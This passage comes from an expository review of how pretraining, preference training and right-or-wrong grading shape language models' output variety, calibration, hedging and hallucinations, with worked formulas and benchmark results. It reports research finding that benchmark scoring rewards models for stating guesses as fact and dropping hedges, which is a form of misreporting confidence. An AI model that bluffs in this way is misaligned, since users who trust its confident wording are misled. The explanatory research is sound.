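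They then fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model's answers more uniform at first. The model that started closest to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before falling back toward 1.

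On programming problems, the median ratios, based on how similar the programs were, were between 0.74 and 1.64 before fine-tuning. Two models were too varied and two were too uniform, and fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1.

At least some of the early uniformity may not come from next-word training, because all four models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and preference training can also reduce variety. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers match people's. If people split 60–40 on a question and the model's answers split 40–60, the ratio is 1 even though the model favors the answer that fewer people chose.

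### Are the probabilities honest?

If pretraining works as a proper score should, a model's probabilities should match how often it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

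The results depended heavily on the question format. The prompt had to list the options, because otherwise the model would divide its probability for a correct answer among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, since even the largest model chose that option too rarely. On true-or-false questions, it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

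Newer models give similar results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pretrained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was between 4 and 10 percentage points. Calibration didn't require much knowledge. The weakest model answered only 49% of the questions correctly, but its gap was about 6 points. (Instruction-tuned versions were more accurate but less well calibrated.)

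*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on the log score should have this effect. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would improve its expected log score from 0.696 to 0.673 (lower is better), if each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Training should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

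They tested this on open questions by sampling 50 answers to each, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

This pattern did not hold when models reasoned step by step on maths problems, where a model usually can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. On grade-school problems, the pretrained models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

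Pretrained models can also be poorly calibrated without any reasoning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort 500 requests by what the user wanted, and calculated their confidence from the probabilities of the words they wrote. The pretrained Qwen2.5-3B had an average gap of 22 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 8.5 for its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning improved calibration in three of the eight model pairs and worsened it in the other five.

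## Training on human preferences: lost variety and lost calibration, 2022 to 2026

Next-word training rewards a model for giving each continuation the probability it has in the data. Preference training, which usually comes later, rewards it for producing answers that people like. That goal does not require the model's probabilities to match how often people say something or how often it is true.

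Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps:

1. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the answer they prefer in each pair.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other.
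3. The training program adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for straying from the model it started as.

The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary text, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In theory, both methods have the same best solution.

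### From a small majority to near certainty

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of raters prefers A. The usual reward model turns this share into a gap between the rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Let x₀ be the starting model's probability of A and x the trained model's. The third step maximises

x r(A) + (1 − x) r(B) − β [x log(x/x₀) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))]

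The first two terms are the expected reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the whole expression is zero when

log(x / (1 − x)) = log(x₀ / (1 − x₀)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Substituting the reward gap gives

x / (1 − x) = x₀ / (1 − x₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

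So the best odds are the starting odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If the two answers start out equally likely, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1, the preference odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
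|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, so the table shows which way the pressure points and not how any particular chatbot behaves.

The amplification is worrying when the majority is unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, and the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If such a flip turned a 55% majority for A into a 55% majority for B, the probability of A at the optimum for β = 0.1 would fall from 88% to 12%.

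If raters disagree only because some of them made mistakes, the majority is probably right and the model should amplify its preference. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model. One setting exactly reproduces the raters' split when the starting model gives the answers equal odds, but in their experiments a setting between that and ordinary preference training worked best.

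### A favourite instead of an average

Suppose a model writes stories about the three-town storm. It starts out equally likely to choose any town, and readers prefer A, B and C in the proportions 40, 35 and 25. With β at 0.1, the optimal model has the storm hit A in 79% of stories, B in 21% and C in fewer than 1%.

Each of these stories has a full storm over a single town, rather than the drizzle over all three that squared error produces. A single smoothed weather map looks wrong because real weather has more detail, but a single story from a preference-trained model may look good, and readers notice the sameness only when they read twenty of them. Researchers call this mode collapse, when a model concentrates on one or a few answers although many are valid.

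Whether collapse is mathematically inevitable depends partly on how collapse is defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a model trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every answer it could initially give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability can still be so low, such as 0.0001%, that the model would almost never give the answer.

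GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal distribution puts most of its probability on one kind of good answer. One reason is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when the KL penalty is weak. The other is that training doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with the same reward, so a good answer that was 90 times rarer than another stays 90 times rarer, however weak the penalty is. The researchers propose raising the rewards of rare good answers until the optimum gives them as much probability as the common ones.

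Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and blame the goal of maximising expected reward, even when good answers have equal rewards. In their idealised model of training, the log of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 30%, and the remaining 20% is on bad answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have a = 0.2. But the commoner one has pa = 0.10 and the rarer one 0.06, so the commoner one pulls ahead.

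The drift starts only if some answers are bad, because a is zero throughout when every answer has the same reward. A KL penalty also opposes the drift, so the argument matters most for training with a weak penalty or none.

### Raters prefer typical text

If raters' small preferences varied at random from prompt to prompt, different prompts would at least have different kinds of favourites. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences lean consistently toward familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

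reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model)

Among equally good answers, the optimum then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as sampling whole replies at temperature 0.5. In the earlier example with one stock reply and ninety specific ones, squaring the probabilities raised the stock reply's share from 10% to 53%.

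Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both highly statistically significant.

Even among equally correct answers, though, typical wording may be clearer, in which case raters were partly rewarding clarity. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, because the fit used log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for an answer of one token but only about 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens. A power of 1.06 has only a mild effect, so typicality bias may explain the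 loss of variety in one-word answers better than in stories.

### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 language models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

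Jiang and colleagues compared the 0.8 similarity with that of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs were above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody can tell whether it is unusual without human answers to the same requests.

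The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time, which seemed to produce only two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several metaphors). Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The answers were still concentrated on one metaphor, which is the pattern the preference formula would produce.

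One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick a word. The first version, with data from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers all 105. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times.

| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
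|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. People name oaks and hammers too, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

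"Serendipity" was a favourite even though it ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 different words that models picked. This rules out the idea that models just pick words according to how common they are, but it doesn't refute typicality bias, which concerns how probable an answer is after a particular prompt.

Prompting a model to answer at random doesn't restore the lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were prompted to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds of the favoured option over its rival exceeded a million to one, and they would exceed 1,000 to one even at a temperature of 2.

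### Which stage removes the variety?

Chatbots usually go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers before preference training, so comparing a finished chatbot with its pretrained version can't separate the effects of the two stages. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity after each stage in Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, by asking it to continue poems. Their diversity score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after DPO, the preference training stage. Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop, although preference training roughly halved the diversity that remained.

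*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It covers three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The "Think" version was trained on step-by-step reasoning from two other models, and the "Instruct" version on a broader mix. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The third version went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

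| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

(The changes are percentages of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, averaged over the tasks.)

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. So the training data seems to matter at least as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some variety. The preference pairs also came partly from other language models' judgements, so the −23 doesn't measure human taste alone. The reinforcement learning, which used no KL penalty, removed little variety on average, but on grade-school maths it removed 37% of the original variety from Instruct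 in a single stage.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it so much that, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers had the same meaning. Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shift toward the common one-word answers in three open training pipelines, and that later stages changed little. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how researchers traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so preferences may have played no part in it.

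Losing some variety was an improvement, because a model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers alone. For instructions with strict format rules, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it did not come from removing wrong answers. For one set of programming problems, only 38% remained. In story writing, the trained models lost 63% of their variety, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues also found two instruction-tuned models whose programs were more varied than people's, so not every trained model starts out too uniform.

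Models also retain some of the variety that seems to be missing. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. On the poem task, this kept Tulu's diversity at about 30% after DPO, nearly three times the figure for an ordinary request. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, up from 1.83. But a plain request for five jokes already reached 2.93, so most of that gain came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. For stories, adding probabilities increased variety, while asking for a list alone hardly helped.

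Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone. They tested turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which recovered no variety and made many answers worse. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that a different kind of change, better prompting, reliably increased variety.

### Training toward one view

Variety matters more when the answers are opinions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Each training run rewarded only one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had not covered. RLHF and DPO also shifted the models towards the rewarded side. Dierking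 and colleagues call this default collapse.

Further training also made it harder for users to override the models' strong default. When told to answer from the other side, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer. Mostly they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. A little extra training in identifying it restored much of the lost flexibility and mostly preserved the default, so the strong default and the lost flexibility are at least partly separate problems. The experiments show what sustained pressure from deliberately one-sided data can do. Ordinary feedback from a mixed group of raters would presumably push less hard in any one direction.

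Training on a proper score instead can move a model toward the real division of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used the log score to train a small Llama model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer in opinion surveys. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature alone lowered the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can flatten the probabilities but can't reorder them. But a version trained on answers from a game show lost much of its creative ability.

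### Confidence after preference training

The same sharpening should harm calibration. Suppose a pretrained model faces many two-option questions on which it gives the first answer a probability of 60%, and that answer is correct 60% of the time. Raters who check the facts will prefer the first answer on 60% of the questions. If the reward model can't tell these questions apart, it learns a 60% preference for the first answer on all of them. With β at 0.1, the final odds are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, so the model gives the first answer 98.9% of the time, although that answer is still correct on only 60% of the questions.

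The sharpened model is better for someone who wants a single answer, because it is right almost 60% of the time, compared with 52% when sampling from the original probabilities. But its probabilities are a much worse guide to how far to trust that answer, and the expected log score worsens from 0.67 to 1.80.

OpenAI published the best-known evidence in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, with two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. OpenAI's post-training combined several steps, so the plots don't isolate the effect of preference training. The newer tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have the same limitation. They found instruction-tuned versions more accurate but less well calibrated, although three of the eight models became better calibrated in the test on sorting users'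 requests. Slocum and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. They kept preference training but changed its penalty to preserve more variety, and calibration on multiple-choice questions improved.

A higher temperature can also undo much of the overconfidence when the answer is a single letter, but it works badly for longer text. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO-trained model at a temperature of 1.4 began a two-sentence story about a doctor and ended it in fragments of computer code.

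### Too few hedges on facts

Most users never see a model's probabilities, only its wording, which raters judge directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. The models seldom mentioned uncertainty unless the prompt called for it. When prompts asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% contained a hedge. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

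Zhou and colleagues traced much of this to preference training and found that raters were biased against uncertain wording. A reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain answers ("The answer is A"), 0.82 for answers with added certainty ("I'm certain it's A") and −1.86 for hedged answers ("I think it's A").

Readers, however, treat a plain answer as a confident one. In an experiment with difficult questions about capital cities, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. If a model simply drops its hedges, people are therefore less likely to check its answers.

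Reward models still had this bias in 2026. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer also made them choose it over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average.

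Raters can reasonably prefer a plain correct answer when the facts are certain. The harm comes when they also mark down hedges in wrong answers, because the language model then has no reason to save hedges for doubtful cases. If half of a model's answers begin with a hedge and raters prefer the plain version 60% of the time, then by the two-answer formula the optimum at β = 0.1 keeps the hedge in fewer than 2% of answers. This removes verbal hedges, but it is still strategic hedging in the meteorologists' sense because the wording no longer reflects the uncertainty. The linear score had a similar effect on forecasters, pushing them to report 100% when they believed 70%.

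Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward model. They found the direction in its internal representations that separates hedged from plain wording, and removed it. Other methods train language models by rewarding them for stating their confidence accurately.

### Too many on contested questions?

People also complain that chatbots won't commit themselves on politics or ethics. This seems to contradict a bias against hedges, but the same procedure could produce both. Suppose 45% of raters want an answer that supports a policy, 45% want one that opposes it, and 10% like a neutral answer best. If supporters and opponents both prefer the neutral answer to the other side's, it wins 55% of comparisons with either one. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives the neutral answer 79% of the time.

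Here the answer raters prefer happens to look like an average, although the training still works by choosing among answers. With the same raters and formula, it could produce bland answers on contested questions and overconfident ones on facts. But this is only an argument about what could happen. If most raters shared one view, the same formula would make the model take sides.

The evidence is thin and somewhat mixed. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety, but its answers still contradicted one another. The Instruct model's answers became more alike in both stance and wording. Neither result shows whether the shared stance was neutral.

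*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) measured how often models refused to answer Swiss political questions. Gemini refused 98% of questions about national votes when they were brief and in German, but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. Grok showed the opposite pattern in French, refusing 50% to 73% of the longer versions and fewer than 9% of the brief ones. Such large swings suggest that refusal depends heavily on how a question's presentation interacts with each model's safety training. They don't show that preference training caused the refusals, and refusing to answer is different from hedging an answer. Testing whether preference training adds hedges on contested questions would require counting hedges in the same model before and after that stage, and comparing the change with the change on factual questions.

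## Right-or-wrong grading and confident guessing, 2023 to 2026

Preference training rewards answers that people like, but many questions have one correct answer, and developers usually grade replies to those as right or wrong. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, and none replied "I don't know". ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

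Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce their argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They say that pretraining makes some of these confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, almost unavoidable, and that right-or-wrong grading then rewards models for keeping them. The group, three of whom worked at OpenAI, first made the case in a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and *Nature* published the revised version in 2026.

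### Facts missing from the training text

Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items that appear exactly once in the sample. About 20% of further, similar birthday questions will therefore concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a guess is right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong.

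Facts that appear once in the training data serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. In the article's supplement, an idealised program memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses the rest, but its error rate is still close to the limit.

The proof compares writing answers with a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Half the statements in this task are true birthdays and half are random wrong dates, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. For people missing from the training text, no method beats a coin toss on average, so it misclassifies half of that 20%, or 10% of all statements. The main theorem is

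error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − corrections

which gives 20% again. One correction is about half a percentage point for birthdays. Another depends on the amount of data, and is about 12 points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion.

The last correction measures a weak form of miscalibration. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the limit allows this because the model's output no longer resembles the training text. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to that text doesn't solve the problem, because pretraining teaches a model how often writers decline to answer, and what those writers don't know differs from what the model doesn't know. The theorem extends a result that Kalai and Santosh Vempala first posted in 2023, which didn't cover prompts or abstention.

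This is all consistent with the log score being strictly proper. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives an honest forecast, but a user who asks once sees a single date stated as fact.

The theorem also doesn't explain every hallucination. Titles of books and papers tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites and in other people's references, yet models have often made up fake ones. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to imperfect models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

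### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it has no idea. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever q is above 0. The birthday guess, for example, has an expected score of 1/365.

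Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards or are leaderboards themselves. Only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A language model grades WildBench answers from 1 to 10, with suggested scores of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. "I don't know" may therefore score below an answer that is partly false.

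A bluff is what forecasters would call strategic hedging, in this case toward certainty. A model might give an answer a 30% chance of being right but state it as fact because that scores better, much as the linear score pushed forecasters to 0% or 100%.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores 0. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of

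q − (1 − q)L

This is positive when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

When t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer.

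| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, and many school exams do it. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, since an invented acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Without that information, a cautious model might lose points because it assumed a stricter penalty than the grader used.

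An equivalent rubric gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. With a single threshold, this score is proper but not strictly proper. At t = 0.75, the model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Testing many thresholds fixes this. Suppose the grader draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and a model with true probability q of being right answers whenever t is below p. Its expected score is

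pq + (1 − p²)/2 = ½ + q²/2 − ½(p − q)²

The score is highest when p = q, and the last term is half the term that makes the Brier score strictly proper. So grading with a wide enough range of stated penalties amounts to using a Brier score for the confidence a model acts on, plus a reward for being right.

### A cautious model and a guesser

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two OpenAI models on it. Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini, using one prompt that stated no rules and another that told the models to make their best guess.

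| Test | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's figures, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun without rules, GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun without rules, o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun with "best guess" prompt, GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun with "best guess" prompt, o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

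In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than that of the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than either.

The rerun shows that o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing rather than greater knowledge. When the prompt instructed both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini and made almost as many errors. Its caution in the earlier test was therefore a default behavior that a one-sentence instruction could change.

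### Telling four models the rules

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026, first without stating any rules and then with an open rubric.

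Each arrow in the table runs from the plain model to the model with the safeguard. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the paper's scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Right, no rules stated | Wrong, no rules stated | Score, prompt states no penalty | Score, prompt states 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
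| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third for Claude and by about two thirds for the others. It also lowered accuracy in every case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the open rubric, the safeguard raised the score whether the penalty for an error was zero or one point.

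The small gains in the no-penalty column have a different cause. Abstaining can't improve the score when wrong answers aren't penalized, so in that test the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Choosing from two attempts could help even a model that never abstains.

Penalising errors without telling the models would also have favoured the safeguard. With 1 point deducted per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rules also helped on its own, because models without the safeguard adjusted to them. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the 1-point penalty. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for its best guess.

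The adjustment was too small for the higher penalties. At 3 and 9 points per error, all four plain models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Rankings under an error penalty

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that deducts a fixed 1 point for each wrong answer. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. In the prompt, the company asks the model to answer only if it is confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. It doesn't give the size of the penalty, so a model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would abstain too often. In practice, the models mostly answered too often.

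Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, although it got 36% of the questions right and Grok 4 and GPT-5 got 39%. When GPT-5 didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time, and otherwise abstained or was partly right. Jackson and colleagues call this percentage the hallucination rate. They acknowledge that a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

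Scores were far higher a year later. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference in scores.

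By accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 comes first, with 68%. A net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If both models kept the same answers, their ranking would depend on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty per error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
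| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon score equally at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. A user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, and one who can't should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. If a penalty of 3 were stated, Fable 5.1 might abstain more and narrow the gap.

The hallucination rate is a poor target by itself because it can rise when a model improves. It divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, so the denominator shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered, has a rate of 22/32, or 69%. If it then answers one of those ten correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but didn't reach the top three on the net score.

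Artificial Analysis also uses the rate in its main index of model ability. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the index and the share of non-hallucinations for 5%. If the index adds these up, the extra right answer in the example gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.11 for non-hallucinations. Murphy found a similar flaw in skill scores.

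### Does the grading cause the guessing?

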